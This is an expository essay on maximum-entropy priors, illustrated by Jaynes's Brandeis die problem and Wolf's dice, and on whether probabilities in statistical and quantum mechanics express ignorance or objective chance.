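Jeffreys' rule derives a prior from the design of an experiment. Jaynes had another rule, for people who know only one or two facts about a quantity. He illustrated it with a die problem at a Brandeis University summer school in 1962. Someone has tossed a die a very large number of times and reports only that the average was 4.5 spots, instead of the 3.5 expected from a fair die. What probability should we give each face on the next toss?

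Many answers fit the report. The die might land only on four and five, equally often, or the probabilities might rise in a straight line from 2.4% for a one to 31% for a six. The maximum entropy rule is to choose, among all distributions with an average of 4.5, the one with the greatest Shannon entropy,

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{6} p_i \log p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of face $i$. The American mathematician Claude Shannon proposed this quantity in 1948 as a measure of information. With natural logarithms, it is zero if one face is certain and 1.792 if all six are equally probable. The distribution with only fours and fives has an entropy of 0.693, and the straight line has 1.595.

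To find the maximum, imagine taking a tiny amount of probability from the one and the same amount from the three, and giving both to the two. The average stays at 4.5. If the entropy is already at its maximum, so small a shift can't change it either, to a first approximation, and this requires $p_1p_3 = p_2^2$. The same argument works for any three neighbouring faces, so each probability must be the same multiple of the one before it. In other words,

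$$p_i = \frac{e^{\lambda i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{6} e^{\lambda j}}.$$

An average of 4.5 requires $\lambda \approx 0.371$, which makes each face about 1.45 times as probable as the face with one fewer spot. The probabilities of faces one to six are 0.054, 0.079, 0.114, 0.165, 0.240 and 0.347, and the entropy is 1.614.

### Adding nothing to the report

Jaynes claimed in 1957 that this distribution is the only unbiased choice, because it is "maximally noncommittal with regard to missing information". Someone who assigns probability only to fours and fives has ruled out a six, although the reported average gave no reason to. In his view, any other distribution with the right average also makes an extra assumption, even if a less obvious one.

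In *Prior Probabilities*, Jaynes (1968) presented the rule as a step towards making priors less arbitrary. Under the rule, if Anna and Ben hear the same report and know nothing else, both must give a six a probability of 34.7%. Jaynes called this assignment objective because it depends on the information and not on the person. But he didn't think the 34.7% was a property of the die, and someone who knew how often each face had come up should give a different number.

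One reason the small difference between 1.595 and 1.614 matters is that, in 1,000 tosses, roughly 70 million times as many sequences have Jaynes's frequencies as have the straight-line frequencies. If all sequences are equally probable, nearly all of those that average 4.5 will have frequencies close to his. Shalizi, in *Maximum Entropy Methods (MaxEnt)* (2006), considers this the real reason the rule often works. He regards the rule as a shortcut for an exact calculation under special circumstances, with no deeper basis in the logic of inference.

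For a die, the circumstances are very special, because all sequences are equally probable only if the die is fair. An average of 4.5 in 1,000 tosses is about 18 standard deviations from the average expected of a fair die. If we still insisted that the die was fair, Jaynes's numbers would describe a toss picked at random from the record, but the probability of a six on the next toss would still be 1/6. Porta Mana (2017), in *Maximum-entropy from the probability calculus*, complains that writers rarely make clear whether their probabilities are for a toss from the record or for the next toss.

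The difference is clear when there are only a few tosses. If two tosses average 5, neither can have been a one, because the other would have needed nine spots. The maximum entropy distribution with an average of 5 gives a one a probability of 2% and a six 48%. The 2% is wrong for the tosses already made, and 48% seems far too high for a six on the third toss, for which Porta Mana would still say 1/6. Jaynes did specify a very large number of tosses, but the rule uses only the average, not the number of tosses.

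### Certain of 3.5 in advance

Before anyone reports an average, the rule gives each face a probability of 1/6. In 1971 Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony investigated what average a follower of the rule should then expect to hear. Suppose Anna thinks the report is equally likely to be 2.5 or 4.5. Following the rule, she plans to give a six a probability of 5.4% if she hears 2.5 and 34.7% if she hears 4.5. By the laws of probability, her degree of belief in a six must now be halfway between the two, 20.1%. The same calculation gives 14.0% for a three, but the rule requires 1/6 for both.

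No other set of probabilities for the report solves the problem. Plotted against $i$, the probabilities $e^{\lambda i}$ curve upwards unless $\lambda$ is zero. An average of such curves also curves upwards, so it can't have the same height at all six faces. Anna can therefore give every face 1/6 only if she is certain that the report will be 3.5. She then gives a report of 4.5 probability zero, so she can't use Bayes' theorem to update her beliefs when she hears it.

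Tribus and Motroni, in *Comments on the Paper "Jaynes's Maximum Entropy Prescription and Probability Theory"*, answered that the result shows that the rule is consistent with Bayes' theorem. They started from the fact that someone who finds all the outcomes equally probable already expects the middle value. Friedman (1973), in *Replies to Tribus and Motroni and to Gage and Hestenes*, stood by the criticism. He seems right, since Anna can expect an average of 3.5 on balance without being certain of it, as she did when she thought 2.5 and 4.5 equally likely.

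The physicist Arthur Hobson defended this certainty. He argued that a prediction can be certain given the data and still turn out wrong if the data leave out something important, such as a weight hidden near one face. In *Comment on the Interpretation of Inductive Probabilities*, Shimony (1973) replied that a die whose centre of mass is closer to one face tends to show the opposite face. To be certain of 3.5, Anna must therefore give zero probability to the centre of mass being in a large part of the die's interior, although she has never examined the die and is supposed to be acknowledging her ignorance.

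Hobson's calculation also treats the tosses as independent. Shimony objected that data containing no information about a link between tosses are not evidence that there is no link. Linero made much the same point about surveys.

### Constraints and data

Jaynes replied in 1978 that his critics had confused two kinds of information. "The expected number of spots is 4.5" is a constraint on a probability distribution. It doesn't describe any event, so nobody can give it a prior probability or put it into Bayes' theorem. "The last 1,000 tosses averaged 4.5" describes an event, so Bayes' theorem applies to it. Anna's opinions about what the report will be are about data, so on this view Friedman and Shimony's proof applies Bayes' theorem to a statement the theorem wasn't made for.

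The distinction is coherent, but it is awkward to apply to the Brandeis problem, because someone has tossed a die and reported the average, and that report is data by Jaynes's test.

The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld argued more generally that the rule conflicts with conditioning, the ordinary Bayesian way of learning that an event has happened. Suppose we hear only that the die landed on an odd number. Conditioning removes the even faces from Jaynes's distribution and scales up the rest, so the probability of a five is 59%. But if we apply the rule afresh, requiring both an odd number and an average of 4.5, the probability of a five is 79%.

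A defender can say that the average of 4.5 was a constraint on tosses in general and no longer applies once we know that this toss is odd. If we drop it and choose the distribution over odd numbers closest to our previous one, measured by relative entropy, we get 59% again. *A resolution of the Borel-Kolmogorov Paradox via the Maximum Entropy Principle* (2025) describes Bayes' rule as a special case of maximum entropy wherever conditioning is unambiguous. Others think that Bayes' theorem is fundamental and derive maximum entropy from it, and *Bayesian Inference and the Principle of Maximum Entropy* (2024) lists several authors on each side. The defence removes the contradiction, but people must still judge for themselves when an old constraint no longer applies.

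Seidenfeld also pointed out that the answer can change if we describe each toss in more detail, for example by including which side faces are visible. The same problem arose with the cubes. With an average of 4.5, the rule gives a six a probability of 35%, but this rises to 42% if a clerk records sixes on the left and right halves of the table as different outcomes.

### An average is not an expected value

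Users of the maximum entropy rule normally turn data into a constraint by setting the expected value equal to the observed average. In *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle*, Uffink (1996) finds Jaynes's argument for doing so unsatisfactory and shows that other ways of turning data into constraints lead to very different probabilities.

With enough tosses, the law of large numbers gives some support to the usual step. If the die really has Jaynes's probabilities, the average of 1,000 tosses has a standard deviation of about 0.05, so an observed 4.5 is unlikely to be far from the long-run average. But even a Bayesian who knew the exact long-run average wouldn't arrive at Jaynes's probabilities.

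Van Enk (2014), in *The Brandeis Dice Problem & Statistical Mechanics*, works out what happens if we treat the reported average as data. He supposes that each face has an unknown chance, or that we judge the tosses exchangeable and so reason as if it did, and starts with a uniform prior over the sets of six chances. After infinitely many tosses averaging 4.5, only the sets with that average remain, and he averages over them.

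| Face | Maximum entropy | Bayesian updating | Standard deviation of the chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.054 | 0.062 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 0.079 | 0.078 | 0.062 |
| 3 | 0.114 | 0.103 | 0.083 |
| 4 | 0.165 | 0.153 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.240 | 0.262 | 0.146 |
| 6 | 0.347 | 0.342 | 0.196 |

The two sets of probabilities are close. The Bayesian's uncertainty about each face's chance, shown in the last column, matters more than the small differences between them. The Bayesian gives a six a probability of 34%, but the standard deviation of its chance is 20 percentage points, because an average reveals little about any single face. This uncertainty affects bets on more than one toss. The Bayesian gives two sixes in a row a probability of about 15.5%, since a first six is evidence that sixes are common, while squaring Jaynes's 34.7% gives 12%. Jaynes accepted that his solution covered only a single toss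 and could not give the probability of a pair of results.

The disagreement is easier to see when the reported average is exactly 3.5. Jaynes's rule gives each face a probability of 1/6, as if we had learned that the die was fair. The Bayesian gives three and four 19% each, and one and six 14% each, because many unfair dice also average 3.5.

With a different prior, a Bayesian can sometimes come close to Jaynes's answer. *Exponential Family Models from Bayes' Theorem under Expectation Constraints* (2015) derives the same exponential formula by Bayesian updating, without mentioning entropy, but it takes the expected value as given, which is the step Uffink questions. Porta Mana starts from observed averages instead. In his model, the prior probability of each set of long-run frequencies is roughly the probability that $L$ tosses of a fair die would produce them. If $L$ is large, and the number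 of actual tosses is much larger still, the Bayesian's probabilities approach Jaynes's. If $L$ is much larger than the number of actual tosses, the reported average barely changes the Bayesian's probabilities.

This also explains Friedman and Shimony's result. The larger $L$ is, the closer the prior comes to certainty that the die is fair and will average 3.5. Someone who uses Jaynes's numbers after the report is therefore behaving like a person who was almost sure of 3.5 beforehand and changed their mind after an enormous number of tosses. Someone could hold that opinion about dice, but it is different from having no opinion. Porta Mana concludes that maximum entropy "is not a principle at all".

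### Guarding against the worst case

Williamson (2023), in *Where do we stand on maximal entropy?*, still defends the rule, but on a different basis from Jaynes, who rejected physical probabilities. Williamson accepts them, and his calibration norm uses evidence about them to set the constraints. This answers part of Uffink's objection. Two tosses with an average of 5 provide very little evidence about a die's physical probabilities, so they impose hardly any constraint. After 1,000 tosses averaging 4.5, he could require an expected value in a narrow range around that figure and choose the distribution with the highest entropy that meets this requirement.

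His argument for maximising entropy is that it protects people from avoidable losses when they don't yet know what decisions they will face. Suppose that when a face comes up, a person who gave it probability $p$ loses $-\log p$, the usual choice of penalty. Under Jaynes's distribution this loss falls by the same amount with each extra spot, so the expected loss depends only on the average. It is 1.61 for every die that averages 4.5, and no distribution can guarantee a lower one. Someone who believes in the straight line would do worse on some of these dice. For example, their expected loss is 1.94 if the die lands on one 30% of the time and on six 70% of the time.

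This is a better argument than the claim that the distribution adds nothing, because it rests on a definite advantage. It will persuade people who want to guard against the worst die that fits the evidence. Ben, who has handled dice and doesn't believe any of them land only on 1 or 6, can reasonably prefer to do well on the dice he expects to encounter.

Williamson has also extended the rule to a formal logic with infinitely many possibilities, where there may be no single distribution of greatest entropy. For example, someone who is 70% sure that everything has some property should be 85% sure that a given object has it, because the remaining 30% is split evenly between the object having the property and lacking it.

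### What was wrong with Wolf's die

Jaynes did think the rule could predict frequencies, provided the constraints include every cause that systematically affects the outcomes. He tested it on data from the Swiss astronomer Rudolf Wolf, who rolled a pair of dice 20,000 times in the mid-nineteenth century and recorded every result. *Wolf's Dice* points out that some faces came up much more often than chance would explain. The white die averaged 3.598.

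| Face | Wolf's count | Rule, given the average | Rule, given also the share of threes and fours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,246 | 3,059 | 3,287 |
| 2 | 3,449 | 3,164 | 3,393 |
| 3 | 2,897 | 3,272 | 2,824 |
| 4 | 2,841 | 3,384 | 2,914 |
| 5 | 3,635 | 3,500 | 3,731 |
| 6 | 3,932 | 3,621 | 3,851 |

Given only the average, the rule predicts 543 more fours than Wolf rolled, an error of about ten standard deviations. Jaynes looked for the cause in how dice are made. Hollowing out the spots removes more material from the six face than from the opposite face, which has one spot. This moves the centre of mass away from the six and makes it land face up more often. The average captures that flaw. But it is also hard to make all three dimensions of a cube exactly equal, and a die that is slightly too long between the three and the four will show those faces less often. When Jaynes added a constraint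 for this second flaw, the largest error fell to about 96 rolls. A standard test of the remaining errors still gives a p-value of about 0.025, so the die may have had a third flaw.

The rule was useful here because its first prediction failed, which led Jaynes to look for another cause. The definition of entropy does not single out the three and the four, so he needed to know how dice are made to explain why those faces mattered. A subjectivist could call that background knowledge, and a believer in chance could call it a discovery about the die's physical chances, but neither would say that Jaynes had predicted how the die would land from ignorance.

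Shalizi adds that a statistician who has all 20,000 results has no reason to reduce them to an average. Physicists, however, can't record what each molecule in a gas is doing and have to rely on a few bulk measurements. In *Lectures on Probability, Entropy, and Statistical Physics* (2008), Caticha concedes that even the expected energy is usually unknown, but justifies using it as a constraint by arguing that it is the quantity one ought to know. Van Enk justifies the choice of energy physically, by pointing out that collisions conserve it. A measurement of the sum of the fourth powers of the molecules' momenta, by contrast, would be out of date after a single collision.

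## Melting ice: whether ignorance can explain what heat does

Ice melts in warm water, but nobody has seen a glass of lukewarm water separate into ice and hot water. Statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that explains heat by the motion of molecules, accounts for this by assigning an extremely high probability to melting. Jaynes thought such probabilities express what physicists don't know about the molecules. His critics object that ice melted long before there were people, so human ignorance can't explain why it melts.

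### A hundred molecules in a box

*A Field Guide to Recent Work on the Foundations of Statistical Mechanics* (Frigg, 2008) begins with a gas that a barrier confines to the left half of a box. When someone removes the barrier, the gas spreads through the whole box and never gathers on the left again. Yet the laws of motion allow it to. If every molecule reversed its velocity at the same instant, the molecules would retrace their paths into the left half.

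A microstate is a complete description of the gas, giving the exact position and momentum of every molecule. For 100 molecules this takes 600 numbers, three for each position and three for each momentum. A macrostate is a coarser description using quantities we can measure, such as the pressure in each part of the box. A great many microstates belong to the same macrostate.

Physicists treat each microstate as a point in a space with 600 dimensions, called phase space. The standard rule for an isolated gas is that, among the microstates with the right energy, regions of equal volume have equal probability. If the molecules hardly affect one another, each is then equally likely to be in either half of the box, independently of the rest. The probability that all 100 are on the left is

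$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{100} \approx 8 \times 10^{-31}.$$

Even if the molecules changed arrangement a billion times a second, we should expect to wait about 40 trillion years for this to happen, roughly 3,000 times the age of the universe. By contrast, the probability of finding between 40 and 60 of them on the left is about 96%. A glass of water contains nearly $10^{25}$ molecules, so the odds there are far more extreme.

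The Austrian physicist Ludwig Boltzmann proposed that a macrostate with phase-space volume $W$ has entropy $k \log W$, where $k$ is a constant. Removing the barrier multiplies the available volume by $2^{100}$, so the entropy rises by $100\,k \log 2$. In its original form, the second law of thermodynamics ruled out any fall in the entropy of an isolated system. Boltzmann and other physicists concluded in the 1860s and 1870s that such a fall is extremely improbable but not impossible.

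### Why the probabilities look like ignorance

In classical mechanics, a system's present microstate fixes its whole future. The microstate of a particular ice cube in a sealed glass either leads to melting within the hour or doesn't, so it seems that the chance of melting in that time must be either 0 or 1. Popper, quoted in Ismael's *Probability in Deterministic Physics* (2009), said this was why so many determinists took probability to be subjective, since that was the only reasonable possibility left to them.

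Jaynes developed this idea in 1957. *Inferential vs. Dynamical Conceptions of Physics* (Wallace 2013) describes Jaynes's approach as treating statistical mechanics as a theory of inference from incomplete information. Someone who knows only the energy of an isolated gas should use the maximum entropy rule, which gives the uniform distribution over microstates with that energy. If the gas can exchange heat with its surroundings and only its expected energy is known, the rule gives each microstate a probability that falls exponentially with that microstate's energy, much like the probabilities for the loaded die. In this approach, entropy measures how much the observer doesn't know.

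On this account, as Wallace puts it, calling a system in equilibrium means that its energy is all one knows about it. A glass with a fresh ice cube would then be in equilibrium for someone who had been told only its energy. Jaynes could reply that this person's predictions would fail as soon as anyone looked at the glass, and that the failure would reveal a missing constraint, as it did with Wolf's die. But this reply leaves out how the ice cube itself reaches equilibrium.

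The rise in entropy is also hard to explain as a matter of ignorance. Suppose Anna knows that all 100 molecules started on the left. As they move, the region of phase space consistent with her knowledge stretches into ever finer threads, but Liouville's theorem implies that its volume never changes. If she kept track of the region, her entropy would stay the same. It rises by $100\,k\log 2$ only when she discards her knowledge of where the gas began, and the gas fills the box whether or not she does. Wallace mentions the defence that nobody knows the exact dynamics or could carry out the calculation. That is a good reason to use a simpler distribution, but it doesn't explain why the simpler distribution predicts so well.

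### Albert's objection

The philosopher David Albert pressed this point in his 2000 book *Time and Chance*, and Huggett sets out the argument in a review of the same title. If the uniform distribution expresses only our ignorance, an explanation of melting describes how our ignorance of the ice's microstate develops into ignorance of a later microstate. That can't be enough to explain why the ice melts, because it would melt whatever we knew.

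Albert thinks the uniform distribution reflects experience. We would soon give up a distribution that made milk likely to separate from coffee. The philosopher Jill North has developed this argument. She argues that the success of such symmetrical probabilities is an empirical matter, which no principle of indifference could guarantee.

The example of the 100 molecules supports her. Someone who knew nothing about gases might treat every number of molecules on the left, from 0 to 100, as equally probable, and so give all 100 being on the left a probability of 1/101, or about 1%, instead of $8 \times 10^{-31}$. Both this distribution and the standard one give any single molecule a 50% probability of being on the left, but the standard one also treats the molecules as independent, which is a strong claim about gases. Myrvold (2012), in *Probabilities in Statistical Mechanics*, warns against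 the illusion that ignorance can "by some sort of alchemy" turn into knowledge. He quotes a textbook whose author found it remarkable that an assumption reflecting "our total ignorance" should agree with experiment.

The choice of variables raises the same difficulty as the cubes, since a distribution that is uniform over a particle's speed isn't uniform over its energy. Physicists use positions and momenta because a distribution that is uniform in those variables stays uniform as the molecules move. This fact about mechanics is a good reason to use the distribution for a system that has reached equilibrium, but it doesn't follow from ignorance.

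This is more of a problem for Jaynes than for a subjective Bayesian, who can let experience with gases shape a prior and doesn't have to claim that it follows from ignorance. Albert's question about explanation applies to both.

### Explaining the prediction or the melting

Caves, Fuchs and Schack, three physicists who defend subjective probability, answer him directly in *Subjective probability and quantum certainty*. They argue that a person's beliefs are part of the reason for predicting that the ice will melt, but not part of the reason it melts. They write that the ice "is indifferent to the agent's ignorance". Learning the ice's exact microstate wouldn't change whether it melted, but someone who knew it could extract more energy from the process than someone who didn't.

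Knowledge can let someone get useful energy from heat. Suppose a box contains one molecule, and a movable partition is slid into the middle. Anna knows that the molecule is on the left, so she can attach a weight that rises as the molecule's impacts push the partition to the right. The molecule slows down as it does this work, and heat from the surroundings speeds it up again. At room temperature, she can gain up to about $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules. Ben doesn't know which side the molecule is on, so he can't tell which way to attach the weight.

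The Scottish physicist James Clerk Maxwell had drawn a similar conclusion in the 1870s. Myrvold (2014), in a later chapter also called *Probabilities in Statistical Mechanics*, recounts Maxwell's view that heat is energy we can't direct as we please. For a being able to follow individual molecules, the distinction between heat and work would vanish. The subjectivist therefore has a point, since how much useful work a gas can supply depends partly on what someone knows and can do. But Anna's knowledge makes a difference only because she uses it to attach the weight correctly. If she left the box alone, the molecule would behave as it does for Ben.

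Caves and colleagues therefore have a good answer to the charge that their view lets beliefs affect how ice behaves. But they haven't yet explained why ice cubes melt so regularly. A subjectivist can explain why one ice cube melted by citing its microstate and the laws of motion. The same explanation applied to every ice cube that has ever melted would be that each happened to start in a microstate that leads to melting. This is true, but it makes the regularity look like an enormous coincidence.

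Some philosophers accept that there is no further explanation. Meacham, in *Contemporary Approaches to Statistical Mechanical Probabilities*, thinks they underestimate how much they give up. Textbooks explain why a gas spreads by pointing out that the overwhelming majority of microstates lead to it, and students feel they understand gases better afterwards. If the probabilities explain nothing, the students are mistaken. It is also hard to see why scientists accepted statistical mechanics in the late nineteenth century, when they already knew that gases spread. Photosynthesis depends on chemical processes that are only overwhelmingly probable, so the usual explanation of it would fail too, as would many other explanations in chemistry and biology.

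A subjectivist can recover part of the textbook explanation. It follows from mechanics, whatever anyone believes, that most of the phase-space volume for ice in warm water leads to melting. But the microstates that actually occur could still lie in the small region that doesn't. To conclude that most actual ice cubes in warm water melt, we need some reason to think that they don't start in that region. The subjectivist can only say that they would bet against it. De Finetti's account of the bent coin had the same gap, because exchangeability explained why people expect a stable frequency but not why the coin produces one.

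### Jaynes's countercharge

In *Probability Theory as Logic*, Jaynes argues that people who look for probabilities in nature commit the mind projection fallacy. They mistake something they have imagined for a real property of nature, or their own ignorance for indeterminacy in nature. He thought statisticians commit the fallacy whenever they call data "random" as if randomness were a property like mass.

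To show that probabilities need not describe physical influences, he considered a counter that registers events at a constant average rate. Suppose it registers ten events in an hour. The probability that exactly five came in the first half-hour is about 25%, however strong the source is. This calculation uses the total for the whole hour to infer what happened in the first half-hour, which the total can't have caused. He added that a hundred different deterministic mechanisms could produce counts that look random, and an experimenter who couldn't find the rule behind them might wrongly claim that there was none.

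The example shows only that some probabilities are inferences, which Lewis, who believed in both credence and chance, would have accepted. The charge also misses Albert's main point. Albert starts from the melting, which is not a projection of anyone's mind, and asks what explains it. Jaynes's warning does apply to anyone who answers only that ice has a tendency to melt, because such a tendency may be just a name for our expectation.

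### Frequencies over time and in imagined collections

One objective alternative identifies the probability of a macrostate with the share of time the system spends in it over an infinite future. The mathematician David Lavis has defended a version of this view. Its mathematical support comes from ergodic theory. Roughly, a system is ergodic if nearly every trajectory eventually visits every region of positive volume in the phase space open to it. George Birkhoff proved in 1931 that such a system, from nearly every starting point, spends a share of its time in each region equal to that region's share of the volume. The uniform distribution would then describe how the molecules behave, regardless of what any observer knows.

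Myrvold's first reservation is that it is very hard to prove that even simple systems are ergodic, and mathematicians have proved that some are not. Lavis allows for this by dividing the phase space into separate regions that no trajectory leaves. Myrvold's second reservation concerns the claim, made by defenders of the approach, that a measurement lasts so long on molecular timescales that it effectively gives an infinite-time average. If that were so, every thermometer reading would be an equilibrium value, and a thermometer could never show a drink cooling.

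For the gas, an average that includes the occasions when all 100 molecules gather on the left would have to cover many trillions of years. Such an average would give the long-run fraction of time that a sealed glass of water contains no ice, but it wouldn't explain why this ice cube melts in the next half-hour. Birkhoff's theorem also holds only for "nearly all" starting points, meaning all except a set of zero volume, so it still relies on volume to decide which starting points we may ignore.

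The American physicist Josiah Willard Gibbs used another kind of frequency. He asked readers to imagine a great number of independent systems with the same macroscopic properties but different microstates. The probability of a region was roughly the share of these systems whose microstates lay in it. This makes the calculations easy to picture, but Wallace asks how an imaginary collection is related to the one real system. Someone has to decide which microstates to include in the collection and how often, which amounts to choosing the probabilities.

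### Chances that summarise the world

The philosopher Barry Loewer starts from Lewis's later theory, in which chances are the probabilities in whichever theory best combines simplicity, informativeness and fit with the world's history. Lewis thought that a deterministic world had no chances other than 0 and 1. Loewer disagrees, and Meacham (2010) explains why. The laws of motion are simple, but they leave out how the world began. Listing the starting position and momentum of every particle would make the theory far too complicated. A probability distribution over starting states adds a great deal of information in one short sentence, so it may belong to the best theory even if the laws are deterministic.

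That theory also needs a statement about the past. Suppose we find half-melted ice in warm water and apply the uniform distribution to every microstate that fits what we see. The distribution correctly predicts that the ice will be more melted in five minutes. But because the laws work equally well in reverse, it also implies that the ice was almost certainly more melted five minutes ago and has since partly refrozen by chance. Remembering that we put the ice in doesn't help, because by the same reasoning our memories are far more likely to have formed by accident than to record what happened. Albert and Loewer therefore add the Past Hypothesis, the claim that the universe began in a particular state of very low entropy, and treat it as a law.

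Critics doubt that this package would be the best theory, because a bell curve centred on the universe's actual starting point is simple and would fit history better than a flat distribution. Loewer answers that the standard for the best theory should favour theories that are useful to creatures like us. Stating where the bell curve is centred would require specifying the microstate of the whole universe, so nobody could use such a theory.

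The answer makes chance depend partly on human interests, though Meacham thinks no more than Lewis's standard of simplicity did. Frigg (2008), in *Chance in Boltzmannian statistical mechanics*, concluded that Loewer could escape the objections only by reading the probabilities as epistemic after all. Frigg and Hoefer (2015), in *The best Humean system for statistical mechanics*, offered a related theory of objective chance that they consider compatible with determinism.

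A more serious problem is that Albert's objection comes back in a new form. If the chance of melting is part of a summary of what happens in the world, and what happens includes all the melting ice, then citing the chance seems to explain the melting partly by itself. Albert favours an account of this kind, in which actual frequencies determine the objective probabilities, so he faces the same question he put to Jaynes. (He goes on to suggest that random quantum events might be the real source of the probabilities.)

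### Typicality

Another approach tries to avoid exact probabilities. The mathematical physicist Sheldon Goldstein argues that nearly all microstates with a given energy belong to the equilibrium macrostate, so a system that starts elsewhere won't stay away from equilibrium for long unless its dynamics or its starting microstate is "ridiculously special". Typical ice therefore melts. The argument works even if the uniform distribution isn't exactly right, provided that the sets of microstates that are tiny under it really are tiny.

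This is attractive, because people who disagree about many probabilities could still agree about which sets are tiny. But the argument also requires the assumption that we may ignore tiny sets, which is Cournot's principle with volume in place of probability. And the states in which there is ice in warm water themselves occupy a very small volume. Myrvold points out that systems far from equilibrium are all around us, so a small volume alone is no reason to think that something won't occur. Like the uniform distribution, the argument also works equally well backwards in time, giving us as much reason to think that half-melted ice came from lukewarm water as to think that it will become lukewarm water.

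### Poincaré's wheel

Myrvold's own proposal combines belief with physics. It relies on the method of arbitrary functions, which the French mathematician Henri Poincaré helped develop. For example, someone spins a wheel with many equal sectors, alternately red and black, and after a fixed time we check which colour is opposite a pointer. We know where the wheel started, but we don't know its speed exactly.

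A small difference in speed becomes a large difference in position as time passes. Any smooth opinion about the speed therefore turns into an opinion about position that covers many red and black sectors almost equally. If the wheel has $n$ sectors and turns without friction for $t$ seconds, then

$$\left|P(\text{red}) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right| \le \frac{\pi V}{2nt}.$$

Here $V$ is the total amount by which a person's probability density for the speed rises and falls. Myrvold compares it to adding up all the climbs and descents on a hike along the curve. If the person spreads their belief evenly over a range of $w$ turns per second, the limit simplifies to $1/(2ntw)$.

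Suppose the wheel has 36 sectors. Anna thinks the speed is anywhere from 1 to 2 turns per second, while Ben is sure it is between 1.5 and 1.6. After one second, Ben's probability of red could still differ from 50% by as much as 14 percentage points. After a minute, Ben's probability is within about a quarter of a point of 50%, and Anna's is within about a fortieth of a point. They have seen no results and still disagree about the speed. The wheel's motion has brought their probabilities of red together, as shared data did with the bent coin.

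Coherence alone doesn't guarantee this agreement. Carl may claim to know the speed to within a ten-thousandth of a turn per second. After a minute, his uncertainty about the wheel's position covers only a fifth of a sector, so he can be sure of red. The wheel would have to spin for about four hours before the formula brought his probability for red within one percentage point of 50%. Myrvold answers that nobody watching a wheel could reasonably claim to know its speed so precisely.

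He therefore defines an "epistemic chance", or almost-objective probability, using both ingredients. A reasonable person with our limited information could hold a range of opinions about the initial state, and under the actual dynamics each opinion yields a probability for a later event. If these probabilities are all nearly the same, within a chosen tolerance, their shared value is the event's epistemic chance. Not every event has an epistemic chance, but when one exists, physics largely determines its value. For example, if the red sectors were twice as wide as the black ones, the epistemic chance of red would be 2/3.

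This means that everyone can be wrong about an epistemic chance. A gambler may not know that the wheel's sectors are unequal. Nobody can calculate how $10^{25}$ water molecules will move, but we can form hypotheses about what the calculation would show and test them by repeating the experiment. Myrvold applies a version of the Principal Principle to epistemic chances, so observed frequencies are evidence about them, as they are about ordinary chances. This explains how probabilities we introduce because of our ignorance can fail an experimental test.

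### From the wheel back to the ice

Myrvold thinks water and gases behave much like the wheel. Suppose we open a thermos and find half-melted ice in lukewarm water. Someone may have filled it a few minutes ago with slightly less ice, or an hour ago with boiling water and a lot of ice. Plausibly, we could not find out which by any measurement of the contents. People with very different opinions about the thermos's history should then make nearly the same predictions about what happens next.

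For a system that has reached equilibrium, the uniform distribution gives the same predictions and is much easier to calculate with, and nobody has to believe it to use it. Anna saw the gas start on the left, so she knows that its microstate lies in an extremely small part of phase space. She can still use the uniform distribution, because that part consists of threads so fine and so widely spread that no feasible measurement would reveal the difference. This is Myrvold's answer to the complaint that Jaynes's observer has to forget something before entropy can rise.

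Myrvold also avoids the conclusion that half-melted ice was probably lukewarm water earlier. He never assumes that all microstates compatible with the present are equally probable, so he doesn't need the Past Hypothesis to correct that assumption. Someone who remembers adding the ice should simply believe it. The wheel shows why the past and the future differ. A reasonable opinion about it, run backwards in time, would belong to someone who had no idea of the wheel's position or speed, yet was certain that the two were matched so exactly that a mark on the rim would reach the pointer in precisely one minute. Hardly anyone could have grounds for such a belief, whereas we often know where a wheel was a minute ago. Myrvold concedes that he hasn't explained why we have records of the past and none of the future.

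The proof for the wheel is rigorous, but for gases he has only plausible arguments. One is that collisions soon spread each molecule's influence so widely that two molecules about to collide have practically unrelated velocities. If so, a wide range of initial opinions should lead to the same prediction about how fast the gas reaches equilibrium.

This only partly answers Albert. The wheel's motion explains why reasonable people agree on 50%, but not yet why half of all spins end on red, because the croupier's actual speeds might all happen to lead to red. For a one-minute spin, the speeds that lead to red lie in bands about a two-thousandth of a turn per second wide, separated by equally narrow bands that lead to black. As long as the actual speeds are spread fairly smoothly across many bands, about half the spins will end on red, whatever anyone believes. Some philosophers who use Poincaré's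 method, including Michael Strevens, therefore base the initial distribution on actual frequencies instead of opinions.

On that reading, the explanation doesn't require an exact chance for every microstate. The dynamics must be right, and actual ice cubes must not start disproportionately often in the rare microstates from which they would fail to melt. A subjectivist can accept both conditions as facts about the world and still hold that every probability is a degree of belief, but can't derive either condition from coherence or ignorance.

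## A spin measurement: whether quantum probabilities can be personal beliefs

A subjectivist can say that an ice cube's microstate settles whether it will melt, so probability measures only what people don't know. Textbook quantum mechanics seems to rule out that explanation. Silver atoms have a property called spin, which causes a suitably shaped magnet to deflect each atom either up or down by a fixed amount. Suppose a laboratory sends atoms through such a magnet and keeps the ones that go up. If these atoms pass through a second magnet pointing the same way, they all go up again. If the second magnet is tilted by 60°, some go up and some go down along its axis, and according to the textbooks nothing about an individual atom settles which it will do.

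The Born rule, which the German physicist Max Born proposed in 1926, gives the probabilities. Physicists write the quantum state of an atom that reaches the tilted magnet as

$$|\psi\rangle = \cos 30^\circ\,|\text{up}\rangle + \sin 30^\circ\,|\text{down}\rangle,$$

where the angle is half the tilt. The number in front of each result is its amplitude, and the rule is to square it. This gives up a probability of 0.75 and down a probability of 0.25.

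In 10,000 trials we should expect about 7,500 ups, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{10{,}000 \times 0.75 \times 0.25} \approx 43$. About 98% of such runs should give between 7,400 and 7,600. Someone who expected half the atoms to go up would be wrong by about 2,500 atoms, or 50 of their own standard deviations, in every competent laboratory that ran the experiment. They would have given a count of 7,500 or more a probability of about 1 in $10^{570}$.

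This gives the frequentist a stronger case than the bent coin did. People learned the coin's 70% by tossing it, but they can calculate the 75% from the angle before sending any atoms through the tilted magnet. Independent laboratories then measure the same value. Srednicki, in *Subjective and Objective Probabilities in Quantum Mechanics*, observes that people don't appear to have any choice about assigning such a probability.

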